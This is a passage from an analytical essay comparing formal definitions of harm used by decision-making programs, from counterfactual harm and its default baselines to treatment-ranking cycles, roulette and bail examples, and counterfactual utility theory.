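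The formula also requires the action to have caused the outcome. The simplest test of causation, the but-for test, is whether the outcome would have been different without the action. Beckers and colleagues think this test misses some harms. They imagine a military drone that bombs a refugee camp just before rebels would have killed everyone in it. The refugees would have died without the bomb too, so by this test the drone did not harm them.

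They instead use a definition of actual causation by Halpern, one of the three authors. It lets us hold some actual facts fixed while we imagine a different action. In reality the rebels did not kill the refugees, because the bomb killed them first. If we hold fixed that the rebels did not kill them and remove the bomb, the refugees live, so the bomb caused their deaths.

For the two treatments, Beckers and colleagues set the default at being cured and compare each treatment with every alternative. Under Treatment 1, 20% of patients die. Treatment 2 would have saved 80% of them, or 16% of all patients, so choosing Treatment 1 caused their deaths. The other 4% would have died whatever the doctor did. Treatment 1 didn't interfere with their disease, so no fact we could hold fixed would save them. Treatment 1 therefore harms 16% of patients.

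Treatment 2 kills the 20% of patients who are allergic to it. Half of them, or 10% of all patients, would have lived untreated, and another 6% would have lived on Treatment 1. The remaining 4% would have died in any case, but Treatment 2 killed them before the disease could. If we hold fixed that the disease didn't kill them, they would have lived without the treatment, so Treatment 2 harmed them too. This brings the share of patients harmed to 20%.

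The whole difference between the treatments comes from the 4% of patients whom nothing could have saved. Under the but-for test, each treatment would harm 16% of patients.

Richens and colleagues object that Treatment 1 counts as harmful only because Treatment 2 exists. If Treatment 2 were unavailable, the harm from Treatment 1 would fall from 16% to 0. They say we would normally call Treatment 1 less effective for those patients rather than harmful.

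They also think that actual causation classifies some decisions as harmful when they aren't. Suppose an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper then shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted a rescue, a second sniper would have shot the soldier instead. But if we hold fixed that the second sniper never fired, a rescue would have worked, so the officer's decision counts as a cause of the death. Intuitively, the officer failed to help the soldier but didn't harm him.

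A program that minimises this kind of harm can also choose the worse of two accidents. Suppose the fence would leave Bob at 50 instead of 60, the collision would leave him at 20, and the default is 90, his welfare if unhurt. The car can only steer into the fence or do nothing. If it hits the fence, we can hold fixed that it did not hit the stationary car. Without the fence, Bob would then be unhurt at 90, so hitting the fence does 40 units of harm. If the car does nothing, the best Bob could have had is the 50 from hitting the fence. Doing nothing therefore does 30 units of harm, so the program lets the cars collide.

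Beckers and colleagues avoid this with a stricter notion, strict harm, which an action does only if the alternative would not have been worse. Hitting the fence then does no strict harm, so the car hits it. They leave this condition out of most of their work on amounts of harm because it rarely matters, but a program that has to choose between two accidents would need it.

### How the verdict depends on the default

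The percentages for the two treatments also depend on the default. With a default action, the table of patients gives these shares harmed:

| Action | Default: no treatment | Default: Treatment 1 | Default: Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Treatment 1 | 0% | 0% | 16% |
| Treatment 2 | 10% | 16% | 0% |

Treatment 1 does less harm than Treatment 2 under the first two defaults and more under the last. The default itself always scores 0.

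Beckers and colleagues use this to criticise a default of no treatment. Under that default, a doctor who treats nobody harms no one, even though half of the patients die. Minimising harm would therefore favour treating nobody over Treatment 2. By their own definition, with being cured as the default, treating nobody harms the 46% of patients who die untreated but would have lived on one of the treatments.

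Richens and colleagues can reply that their agent maximises U − λh rather than simply minimising harm. This value is 0.5 for no treatment and 0.8 − 0.1λ for Treatment 2, so the agent prefers to treat nobody only if λ is above 3. But they used a λ of 100 for the aripiprazole doses, arguing that medicine requires a high ratio of benefit to harm. If Treatment 2 were the only treatment available, an agent with that λ would let 50 of every 100 patients die untreated rather than give all 100 a drug on which 20 would die.

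A default level of utility can also reverse a verdict. Beckers and colleagues describe a doctor choosing between medication and surgery. Medication keeps the patient stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery kills him with probability p, for a utility of 0, and otherwise cures him, for a utility of 1.

Suppose first that the patient finds anything short of full health unacceptable, so the default is 1. Medication leaves him 0.5 worse off if surgery would have cured him, so its expected harm is 0.5(1 − p). Surgery leaves him 0.5 worse off if it kills him, because medication would have kept him at 0.5, so its expected harm is 0.5p. If p is 0.1, the expected harms are 0.45 for medication and 0.05 for surgery, so the doctor should operate. *Quantifying Harm* gives them as 0.5 and p, omitting the cap in its formula, but this leads to the same decision.

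If the patient has instead taken the medication for years and is used to it, the default is 0.5. Medication then does no harm, while surgery still has an expected harm of 0.5p, or 0.05. (A misprint in the paper assigns this amount to the medication.) The doctor should now prescribe the medication, although the patient's prospects are the same as before. With p at 0.1, the recommendation switches from medication to surgery when the default rises above about 0.56.

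Beckers and colleagues see this as an advantage, since it expresses the idea that we shouldn't risk a bad outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. But with the default at 0.5, the size of the risk makes no difference. Even if surgery killed only one patient in a billion, it would have some expected harm and the medication would have none, so minimising harm would mean choosing the medication over an almost certain cure.

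### Looking for a principle

Neither group offers a rule for choosing the default. Beckers and colleagues say that many factors can matter, and give the example of people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending his life. Richens and colleagues leave the choice to whoever asks the question, as with the baseline in a drug trial. In their view, we can't say whether a treatment is harmful, or whether it is effective, until we choose what to compare it with.

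One possible rule is to treat doing nothing as the default. This works for a passer-by with no duty to help, but it implies that a doctor who ignores a patient in his care does no harm.

Another default is what people normally do or expect. Beckers and colleagues point out that a diner who leaves no tip seems to harm the waiter in the United States, where he depends on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. Similarly, a golfer who keeps a set of clubs doesn't usually harm a friend who would have liked them, but might harm a caddy to whom the golfer has given new clubs every season.

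But custom is a poor guide when people are used to bad treatment. If a hospital has always left one group of patients in pain, those patients may expect nothing better, and a default based on their expectations would count leaving them in pain as harmless. The patient who got used to his medication is a mild case of this problem.

Beckers and colleagues describe a case that counts against using professional standards as the default action. A doctor prescribes the standard drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. Because the doctor took the default action, the measured harm is 0. Richens and colleagues reply that no action does harm compared with itself, and that here we should compare the drug with no treatment. That is a good answer for someone judging a past case, who can make several comparisons, but a program choosing a treatment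 needs the comparison to be specified before it acts.

A more recent definition, from *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), has no fixed default. It compares any two actions and counts the individuals who would do worse under the one that does better on average. Treatment 2 does better on average than no treatment, so its harm rate in that comparison is 10%. But this definition gives a number to each pair of actions rather than to each action, so a program would still need a consistent way to rank the actions from those numbers.

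There is some evidence that people's own defaults shift. Beckers and colleagues cite experiments by Rigoli and colleagues in which people chose differently between the same gambles when the context was one of low rewards rather than high ones, even though they knew that the context didn't affect the odds. A shifting default could explain this, as could a shifting utility function. But even if people's defaults do shift, that wouldn't settle which default a designer should use, and some designers would benefit from a low one. If a car maker set the default at the level of a minor injury, a minor injury caused by its cars would never count as harm.

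### Harm concentrated on one group

Beckers and colleagues answer Norcross with a fixed penalty, which has problems of its own. They add this penalty, α, to the sum of everyone's harm when the average harm in an identifiable group exceeds the population average by β. The modeller lists the groups in advance.

The penalty makes the score jump. Suppose a population of 100,000 includes a group of 1,000, with α at 2,000 and β at 0.5. A policy that does 0.50 units of harm to each member of the group, and none to anyone else, scores 500. The average harm in the population is 0.005, so the gap is 0.495, which is just too small to trigger the penalty. If the policy does 0.51 units to each member, the gap is about 0.505, the penalty applies, and the score is 510 + 2,000 = 2,510.

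Harming everyone else can remove the penalty. Suppose the policy also does 0.01 units of harm to each of the other 99,000 people. This adds 990 units of harm but raises the population's average to 0.015, which narrows the gap to 0.495. The score falls from 2,510 to 1,500. A program using this measure would therefore do a small harm to 99,000 people even though this doesn't help the 1,000.

Once a policy has incurred the penalty, moving more harm onto the same group does not increase it, and neither does disproportionately harming a second group. Beckers and colleagues call their proposal a sketch, and a penalty that grew smoothly with the gap would at least remove the jump. But it could still reward harming everyone else, because that would narrow the gap.

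They apply the penalty to a famous case in which a hospital could kill Billy, a healthy passer-by, and use his organs to save five patients. Their main answer is that if the default for each person is his current state of health, killing Billy harms him, while letting the patients die of their illnesses harms nobody. They suggest that we could instead treat Billy as a group of one, whom the hospital would harm disproportionately.

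That alternative depends on how many people are in the model. Suppose each death counts as 1 unit of harm, including the deaths of the patients, and β is 0.5. If the model contains only Billy and the five patients, killing Billy gives an average harm of 1/6. His own harm exceeds this by 5/6, so the penalty applies. Letting the five die gives an average of 5/6, which each patient's harm exceeds by only 1/6, so there is no penalty. Killing Billy therefore counts as more harmful than letting the five die whenever α is above 4.

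Adding 94 bystanders whom neither choice affects lowers the average harms to 0.01 and 0.05, so the harm to Billy or to each patient exceeds the average by more than 0.5. Both choices therefore incur the penalty, the scores are 1 + α and 5 + α, and by this measure the hospital should kill Billy.

### The cost of computing harm

Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action harmed someone, by their definition, is DP-complete, which means it combines two kinds of hard problem. A program has to find an alternative action, and a set of facts to hold fixed, that would have given a better outcome. It also has to confirm that no smaller part of the action would have been enough to cause the harm. A program can check a proposed answer to the first problem quickly, but finding one may take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. A model with 20 variables has about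 a million sets of facts that a program might hold fixed, and a model with 50 has more than a million billion.

Computing the amount of harm is complete for the complexity class FP^NP[log n]. A program can list the possible amounts in order, check whether the harm is at least as large as the middle one, discard the half of the list that this rules out, and repeat. The number of checks grows only with the logarithm of the size of the problem, but each check can be hard.

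They don't expect this to matter much in practice. Many models of interest have few variables, each with few possible values, so a program can try every combination. Large policy models often have many people in the same position, which should reduce the work. Where the but-for test is good enough, the program only has to check the alternative actions.

Richens and colleagues are less optimistic. Even their simple model of aripiprazole allows any dose and any degree of improvement, so a program can't list all the possibilities. In the case that both groups use as their main example, the but-for shortcut gives Treatment 1 and Treatment 2 the same 16%, so it misses the difference that the definition was supposed to explain.

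## Counting the patients made worse off: a cycle among three treatments

Measuring the size of a harm requires a utility for every outcome, and people disagree about utilities. The harm rate in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* avoids this problem by counting the patients who do worse on a treatment than they would have done otherwise, which requires only a ranking of outcomes from worst to best. But *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2026) shows that this count can rank three treatments in a cycle.

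### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Their example is hypothetical. The patients have latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. There are six possible outcomes, from worst to best:

1. death from tuberculosis within a year
2. tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics
3. tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics
4. latent tuberculosis, as before
5. a cure with some side effects
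6. a cure without side effects

| Option | Results |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 of patients die (1) and 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis (4) |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop strongly resistant tuberculosis (2), because they don't complete the unpleasant course, and 1/2 recover with side effects (5) |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop the less resistant kind (3) and 1/6 recover without side effects (6) |

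Suppose a hospital starts by giving no treatment, and adopts a new treatment whenever at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse.

A trial compares strong antibiotics with no treatment. Half the patients given strong antibiotics recover, and they are better off than they could have been untreated. The other half develop resistant tuberculosis, which is an improvement only for those who would have died untreated, at most 1/6 of all patients. Strong antibiotics therefore benefit between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, so the hospital adopts them.

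Another trial compares weak antibiotics with strong ones. Half of patients would have outcome 2 on strong antibiotics, so they do better on weak ones whatever the result. The other half would recover with side effects on strong antibiotics, so they do better only if weak ones cure them without side effects, which happens to at most 1/6 of all patients. As before, between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients benefit from the change, so the hospital switches to weak antibiotics.

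A patient does better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics if she would keep her latent infection without the drug but develop a resistant one with it. Each of these outcomes happens to 5/6 of patients, so both happen to between 2/3 and 5/6 of them. After two apparent improvements, the hospital has therefore left at least two-thirds of its patients worse off than if it had treated nobody.

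The exact shares depend on how one patient's potential outcomes are related. If they are independent, so that a patient's outcome under one option says nothing about her outcome under another, the shares are:

| Comparison | Share who do better on the first | Out of 36 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Strong antibiotics against no treatment | 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12 | 21 |
| Weak antibiotics against strong | 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12 | 21 |
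| No treatment against weak antibiotics | 5/6 × 5/6 = 25/36 | 25 |

Transitivity fails however the outcomes are related. When the shares of patients made worse off are as low as possible, strong antibiotics tie with no treatment, and weak antibiotics tie with strong ones. Transitivity would then require weak antibiotics to rank at least as high as no treatment, but no treatment still ranks higher.

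### Dice with the same cycle

The independent case works like a game in which two of three dice are rolled and the higher roll wins. The no-treatment die has the faces 1, 4, 4, 4, 4, 4, the strong die has 2, 2, 2, 5, 5, 5, and the weak die has 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 6. Each die usually loses to one of the others.

Cycles like this aren't rare, although Sawant and Stensrud say they constructed their example carefully to give a clean one. *Intransitive Dice* (2013) examines all the dice that, like these three, have faces from 1 to 6 that add up to 21. There are 2,333 sets of three in which no two dice tie, and 577 of them, about a quarter, form a cycle. Across these sets, when A beats B and B beats C, C beats A almost as often as A beats C. These dice all have the same average, though, and cycles should be less common among treatments whose average results are far apart.

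Medical researchers sometimes compare every patient in one group with every patient in another, then divide the first group's wins by its losses to get the win ratio. *Non-Transitivity of the Win Ratio* (2023) reports a cycle in real data, among the four groups of a large randomised trial that measured how long patients lived. The win ratios in that cycle were very weak, but the paper also shows that stronger ones can form cycles.

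### Why counting goes wrong

The cycle would remain even if we knew exactly what would happen to each patient under every option. Sawant and Stensrud describe a population in which healthier patients tend to do better on everything:

| Share of patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/3 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 1/6 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

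(Their paper gives the third group outcome 6 on weak antibiotics, a misprint that would contradict the trial results.)

Switching from no treatment to strong antibiotics makes two-thirds of these patients better off, as does switching from strong to weak antibiotics, and from weak back to no treatment. Over the full cycle, every patient goes up one place twice and down two places once. The count therefore includes two gains and one loss for each patient, although they all end where they started.

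The count goes wrong because it ignores how much better or worse off each patient is. A patient who loses a cure and ends up with resistant tuberculosis counts the same as one who avoids some nausea.

A cycle needs at least three options, so researchers who compare one treatment with a placebo will never find a cycle. A cycle also can't occur when there are only two outcomes, such as life and death, however many treatments there are. All gains and losses are then the same size, so ranking treatments by this count is the same as ranking them by survival, as Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) explain in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*. A ranking by survival is transitive, so it can't contain a cycle.

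### Giving harm more weight

The hospital could give harm extra weight, as Richens and colleagues' agent does. It would then switch treatments only if the share of patients who benefit is at least w times the share who do worse, where w is greater than 1.

In the independent case, the first two switches each help 1.4 times as many patients as they harm, and the return to no treatment helps about 2.3 times as many as it harms. If w is 1.2, the hospital still repeats the cycle. If w is 2, a hospital using weak antibiotics stops treating, but hospitals using strong antibiotics or no treatment don't switch. If w is 3, no hospital switches. A large enough weight stops the cycle here, but it leaves hospitals with identical patients using different treatments because they started with different ones.

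No fixed weight prevents every cycle, either. With 12 treatments and 12 ranked outcomes, each switch could move 11/12 of patients up one place and drop the rest from the top to the bottom. Even with w at 10, the hospital would make every switch and return to its original treatment after 12 switches.

With only two outcomes, extra weight can't produce a cycle, but it can still lead to more deaths, as it could with Treatment 2. *Counterfactual Optimization of Policy Interventions* (Scauda, Freidling and Zhao, 2026) discusses an example by Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl in which a treatment lowers the death rate by 28 percentage points in both women and men. It harms no women, but among men it saves 49% and kills 21% who would otherwise have lived. If w is 3, men don't get the treatment, because 49 is less than 3 × 21. As a result, 28 more of every 100 men die than if they had been treated.

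Someone might defend this by saying that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that withholding the drug from someone it would kill saves one life, and so does giving it to someone it would save, so the two decisions look equally valuable.

Scauda and colleagues think a policy-maker should accept that some people will do worse and limit how many. Their method maximises the average outcome while keeping the worst-case harm, compared with current treatment, below a set limit. Groups with the most expected gain per unit of worst-case harm get priority. In one of their examples, the best treatment would raise one group's success rate from 15% to 65% and another's from 55% to 95%, but up to 15% of the first group and 5% of the second could do worse. The gain per unit of worst-case harm is about 3.3 (50/15) for the first group and 8 (40/5) for the second,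 so the second group is treated first.

This method can't cycle, because it changes treatments only to raise the average. But its limit on the share of patients made worse off applies to each change separately. Suppose the limit is 10% and strong antibiotics have the best average. They could harm up to half of the patients who switch from no treatment, so the hospital may switch a fifth of its patients at once. If it resets its baseline after each round, everyone will be on strong antibiotics after five rounds, and up to half could be worse off than at the start.

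### What a trial can show about the share harmed

As the example of drugs A and B showed, a trial can't determine the share of patients harmed, because nobody can observe the same patient under two treatments at once. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) notes that people commonly misunderstand this, and that determining the share who benefit requires strong, untestable assumptions.

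A trial does set a lower limit as well as the upper one that Richens and colleagues use. If a share d₁ of patients die on the treatment and d₀ die without it, then:

max(0, d₁ − d₀) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(d₁, 1 − d₀)

If half of patients die with a drug and half die without it, the drug could harm anywhere from 0% to 50% of them. With more than two outcomes, a trial can sometimes prove that a treatment harms people even when it is no worse on average. Strong antibiotics leave at least a third of the tuberculosis patients worse off than no treatment, although no one could say which patients.

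Knowing more about the patients can narrow the range. Suppose a blood test divides them into two equal groups and, with or without the drug, 10% die in one group and 90% in the other. The formula gives at most 10% harmed in each group, so the overall range shrinks to 0% to 10%. *What's the Harm?* (2022) proves that limits calculated group by group with this formula are the tightest the data allow.

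Data from outside the trial can also help. Suppose that only 20% of similar patients die when they choose whether to take the drug. Then at least 30% of them would die if treated but live because they decline the drug. Sarvet and Stensrud observe that we could use this information by letting patients choose, without estimating harm to anyone. They prove that such data improve decisions based on average results exactly when the data raise the lower limit on the share of patients harmed.

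### Ranking treatments by expected utility

Sawant and Stensrud recommend comparing averages instead of counting patients. They replace counterfactual harm with what Sarvet and Stensrud call interventionist harm. A treatment is harmful in this sense if patients with the same relevant features have a lower expected utility on it than they would otherwise.

A trial can measure both averages that the interventionist definition compares. Once the utilities are fixed, each treatment has a single expected utility, so the ranking is complete and transitive. Koch and colleagues reply that counterfactual preferences are transitive too, if we define them over all of a patient's potential outcomes.

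The interventionist definition also fits some of medical practice. A doctor who prescribes a drug that trials found as good as the standard one has taken due care, even if this patient would have done better on the standard drug. Sarvet and Stensrud add that patients can almost never learn what would have happened under a different treatment, so no one can check directly whether a policy based on counterfactual harm has worked.

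But if sex is the only feature we know, the definition treats the men and women in Mueller and Pearl's example alike, even though the drug kills 21% of the men and none of the women. Sarvet and Stensrud's *Rejoinder* (2024) reports that Mueller and Pearl object strongly to leaving counterfactuals out of the definition of harm.

Expected utility also brings back the problem that counting was supposed to avoid, which is how to choose the utilities. If each outcome's utility is its place in the list, from 1 to 6, all three options have an expected utility of 3.5. Sawant and Stensrud give two other scales that keep the outcomes in the same order:

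| Outcome | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Death | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Strongly resistant tuberculosis | 3 | 1 |
| 3. Less resistant tuberculosis | 4 | 5 |
| 4. Latent tuberculosis | 5 | 8 |
| 5. Cure with side effects | 9 | 9 |
| 6. Cure without side effects | 10 | 10 |

The expected utilities are:

| Option | Scale A | Scale B |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| Strong antibiotics | 6.0 | 5.0 |
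| Weak antibiotics | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Scale A ranks strong antibiotics first and no treatment last, while Scale B reverses that order. Most of the difference comes from latent tuberculosis, which Scale B rates almost as highly as a cure and Scale A does not. The three options can come out in any order depending on the utilities chosen, so the trial results alone don't favour any of them.

A hospital that counts only survival or only cures still chooses utilities, because it gives several different outcomes the same number. If it counts only survival, strong and weak antibiotics tie for first place, because nobody dies on either. If it counts only cures, strong antibiotics come first with a cure rate of 1/2, against 1/6 for weak antibiotics and 0 for no treatment.

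## Ranking actions by what would have happened otherwise

Expected utility ranks treatments consistently, but it ignores what would have happened to each patient otherwise. It therefore can't express the idea behind "first, do no harm", that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Koch and colleagues argue that a measure can include this idea and still be consistent. Their paper is partly a reply to an example about two guns.

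### Two games of Russian roulette

Gelman and Mikhaeil (2025), in *Russian roulette*, imagine someone who has to play the game. Her present gun kills with a probability of 1/6, and she can switch to one that kills with a probability of 1/7. Suppose she judges the switch by a do-no-harm rule on which a loss counts twice as much as a gain. Switching scores +0.5 if it saves her life, −1 if it kills her and 0 if it makes no difference. If the results of the two guns are independent, there are four possibilities:

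| With the 1/6 gun | With the 1/7 gun | Probability | Score for switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 5/6 × 6/7 = 30/42 | 0 |
| dies | lives | 1/6 × 6/7 = 6/42 | +0.5 |
| lives | dies | 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 | −1 |
| dies | dies | 1/6 × 1/7 = 1/42 | 0 |

The expected score is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −2/42, or −1/21. By this rule she should keep the deadlier gun, a conclusion Gelman and Mikhaeil say makes no sense.

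Gelman and Mikhaeil blame the rule's use of outcomes that never happen. In the classical theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, two options that offer the same chances of the same outcomes are equally good. A rule that also depends on outcomes that never happen can violate this requirement. Gelman and Mikhaeil think it should then be possible to construct a money pump, or some other case in which the rule gives nonsensical advice. They offer the advice about the guns as such a case and don't construct a money pump.

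The result depends on assuming independence. Let h be the probability that switching kills her. The new gun's probability of killing her is lower by 1/42, so the probability that switching saves her is h + 1/42. The expected score is then 0.5(h + 1/42) − h = 1/84 − h/2, which is negative whenever h is above 1/42. Firing the two guns any number of times would show only that h is between 0 and 1/7.

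The rule also favours whichever gun she starts with. If she started with the safer gun, switching to the deadlier one would score 0.5 × 5/42 − 6/42 = −1/12, so she would again keep the gun she started with.

### The same numbers in a courtroom

Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers can lead to a sensible decision in another setting. A judge must decide whether to release an arrestee or demand cash bail, which may keep the arrestee in jail until trial. Suppose that 5/6 of arrestees would avoid rearrest if released, and 6/7 would avoid it under bail. If the two outcomes are independent, bail prevents the rearrest of 6/42 of arrestees and leads to the rearrest of 5/42 who would otherwise have avoided it. A judge might give more weight to the people whom the state harms by coercion, and so release arrestees even though bail would reduce the rearrest rate. Koch and colleagues conclude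 that a utility function expresses someone's aims in a particular setting, and can be reasonable in one setting and absurd in another.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because bail burdens everyone who has to pay it. If the judge counts each demand for bail as more than 1/42 as bad as a rearrest, they will rank release higher without considering what would have happened otherwise.

Gelman and Mikhaeil's paper contains an example that better supports the do-no-harm rule. An antidote to a deadly snakebite works for everyone except the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition. A new antidote works for everyone except the 1/7 with a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as for the guns, but switching antidotes would kill patients with the second condition whom the current antidote saves. Gelman and Mikhaeil think someone might reasonably want to avoid this.

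### Putting unrealised outcomes into the description

In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, an agent ranks lotteries, which give the probability of each outcome. Koch and colleagues replace each outcome with a full description that includes the action, its outcome and the outcome every other action would have had. The description can also include known facts about the person, such as age.

With two actions and two outcomes, there are eight possible descriptions of what happened and what would have happened otherwise. "She switched and died but would have lived" and "she switched and died and would have died anyway" are different results, so an agent can give them different utilities.

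They then apply von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms to lotteries over these descriptions. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity. The other two, independence and continuity, concern gambles between any lotteries P, Q and R. Independence requires that if P is better than Q, then a gamble between P and R is better than a gamble between Q and R with the same probability of R. Continuity requires that if P is better than Q and Q is better than R, then some gamble between P and R is better than Q, and another is worse than Q.

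According to their theorem, an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms if and only if we can give each full description a utility such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. Koch and colleagues call this an immediate application of the original theorem, which holds for lotteries over any finite set of results, including these longer descriptions. If we add the axiom that unrealised outcomes are irrelevant, we get standard utilities again.

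The axioms are demanding because they require the agent to rank both different actions in the same population and actions in different populations, for example when a budget covers a programme in only one of two cities.

The longer descriptions can also explain choices that seem to violate independence. In experiments by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, most people preferred a certain $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000, but most also preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance cut to a quarter, so independence seems to require the same preference in both. Koch and colleagues attribute the pattern to regret. Someone who turns down a certain $3,000 and wins nothing knows exactly what she gave up, while someone who loses a 20% gamble would probably have lost the other one too. Once the descriptions include what she gave up, the second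 pair is no longer a scaled-down copy of the first.

The theorem rebuts the objection that the do-no-harm rule is incoherent. In Koch and colleagues' version of the roulette example, keeping the deadlier gun has an expected utility of 5/42 and switching has one of 3/42. This ranking is consistent, but it favours the deadlier gun, which makes it terrible advice for someone who wants to live. Koch and colleagues would say that such a person should use a different utility function.

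### Averaging before comparing

Gelman and Mikhaeil's own repair keeps the do-no-harm rule but treats each potential outcome as random. The player then has a 5/6 chance of survival with one gun and a 6/7 chance with the other, and nothing about her determines which gun would kill her. If we calculate these chances before applying the rule, switching scores 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84, so she should switch. In the snakebite case, the patients' genes determine the outcomes, so the rule still favours the old antidote.

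One of Koch and colleagues' three objections is that the original rule covers only living (1) and dying (0), and can be extended to probabilities in many ways. If y₀ and y₁ are her outcomes with the old gun and the new one, we can write the rule's score for switching as 0.5(1 − y₀)y₁ − y₀(1 − y₁). With 5/6 and 6/7, this gives −1/21 again, so the rule favours keeping the deadlier gun.

They also point out that the repaired rule always picks whichever of the two options has the higher chance of survival. Halving a gain doesn't change its sign, so the extra weight on harm doesn't affect the choice.

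Their remaining objection is that the repair violates independence. Suppose a treatment saves everyone in one town and kills everyone in another. Koch and colleagues give treatment a score of 0.5 when it raises the chance of survival and 0 when it lowers it, ignoring the size of the gain, unlike Gelman and Mikhaeil. If 40% of a mixed population comes from the first town and 60% from the second, survival is 40% with treatment and 60% without, so treatment scores 0, the same as in the town where it kills everyone. But independence requires treatment to rank higher in the mixed population, because it saves 40% of the people there.

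Gelman and Mikhaeil could answer the complaint about extra weight by pointing to the snakebite, where the weight still matters. But their repair then requires us to decide which outcomes depend on the person and which on chance, and they admit that this can be unclear. Suppose a company is about to lose every customer whose Social Security number is divisible by 6, and could instead lose those whose numbers are divisible by 7. Each customer's fate is fixed under either option, but the two groups don't differ in any way that matters, so Gelman and Mikhaeil think it could make sense to treat this case like roulette.

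### Choosing among three actions

A program that ranks full descriptions still has to choose an action. Koch and colleagues describe two methods, which they call projections, for using the ranking to choose the action.

The **menu-dependent projection** compares each action only with the others in the current option set. Suppose a program has three plans, and each is equally likely to lead to any of three levels of welfare:

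| Plan | Possible levels of welfare |
|---|---|
| A | 2, 4 or 9 |
| B | 1, 6 or 8 |
| C | 3, 5 or 7 |

Suppose the results are independent, and a plan has a utility of 1 if it turns out better than the alternative and 0 otherwise. When only two plans are available, A does better than B in 5 of the 9 combinations of results, B does better than C in 5, and C does better than A in 5. The plans form a cycle, as the tuberculosis treatments did.

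The program could instead rank all three plans at once by how many of the others each one beats. Each plan beats one other on average, so all three tie. But if B becomes unavailable, C ranks above A. This method avoids the cycle, but it makes the ranking of A and C depend on whether B is available.

Koch and colleagues show that pairwise comparison is transitive for all probabilities and all relations between the potential outcomes only if the utility is the sum of two parts. One part depends only on the realised outcome, and the other is the same whichever action the program takes. The second part can't affect any choice, so a program that compares actions in pairs is sure to avoid cycles only if it ignores what would have happened otherwise.

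The **context-dependent projection** starts from a fixed list of actions, called the context. The program scores each action once, using the potential outcomes of every action on the list. Because these scores are fixed, the ranking cannot contain cycles, and removing an action never changes the order of the rest. For example, if a car can brake, swerve or hit the fence, the program scores all three together. If another vehicle then blocks the swerve, the program keeps the scores for braking and hitting the fence.

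The ranking of two actions can still depend on which other actions are on the list. In one of Koch and colleagues' examples, action A always succeeds and action B succeeds half the time. The utility of A is 1 if a third action would have failed and 0 otherwise. The utility of B is 1 if B succeeds. If the third action would succeed a quarter of the time, A scores 3/4 and ranks above B, which scores 1/2. If it would succeed three-quarters of the time, A scores 1/4 and ranks below B, even though A never fails. The third action has this effect even when it is on the list but unavailable.

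Koch and colleagues recommend the context-dependent projection for the tuberculosis case but don't propose a utility function. Suppose we score each option by the average number of other options whose outcomes it beats for a patient, treating the outcomes as independent. Giving no treatment scores 40/36, strong antibiotics 36/36 and weak antibiotics 32/36, so the cycle disappears and the hospital treats nobody. If we leave out weak antibiotics, strong antibiotics beat no treatment by 21/36 to 15/36. Someone therefore has to decide whether a drug that the hospital doesn't stock belongs in the context, and the theory has no rule for this, just as it has none for choosing the default.

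### Describing a cycle away

Koch and colleagues hold that even the cycle among plans A, B and C violates none of their axioms. They describe choosing A over B differently from choosing A over C, because different things would have happened otherwise. Their ranking of these descriptions contains no cycle, since choosing A over B, B over C and C over A tie for first place and the three opposite choices tie for last. But a program that followed this ranking in pairwise comparisons would still replace B with A, A with C and C with B, and could repeat this forever.

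The philosopher John Broome raised a general objection to removing cycles in this way. His *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) discusses the view that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. In his best-known example, Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering.

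Maurice doesn't seem irrational, and we can remove the cycle in his preferences by distinguishing two ways of staying at home. He likes staying at home when the alternative is Rome, but dislikes it when the alternative is mountaineering. He then prefers staying at home without cowardice to Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home as a coward.

But this works for every cycle. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives a general method. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we replace A with "A when the alternative is B", ranked above B, and "A when the alternative is C", ranked below C. His example is an investor who wants only the highest return, but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. The method makes even these preferences transitive, so if we may always use it,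 requiring transitivity rules out nothing.

Broome concludes that we need limits on how people may describe outcomes. He suggests treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we could allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in such a way. Cowardice could justify Maurice's distinction, but nothing comparable justifies the investor's.

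This test also helps explain the disagreement about roulette. A doctor may have good reason to care whether the old antidote would have saved a patient, since her genes made the new one deadly. It is much harder to see why a roulette player should care how a different gun would have fired. On Broome's view, the mistake in the roulette example would be to treat a player's death as worse because the other gun would have spared her.

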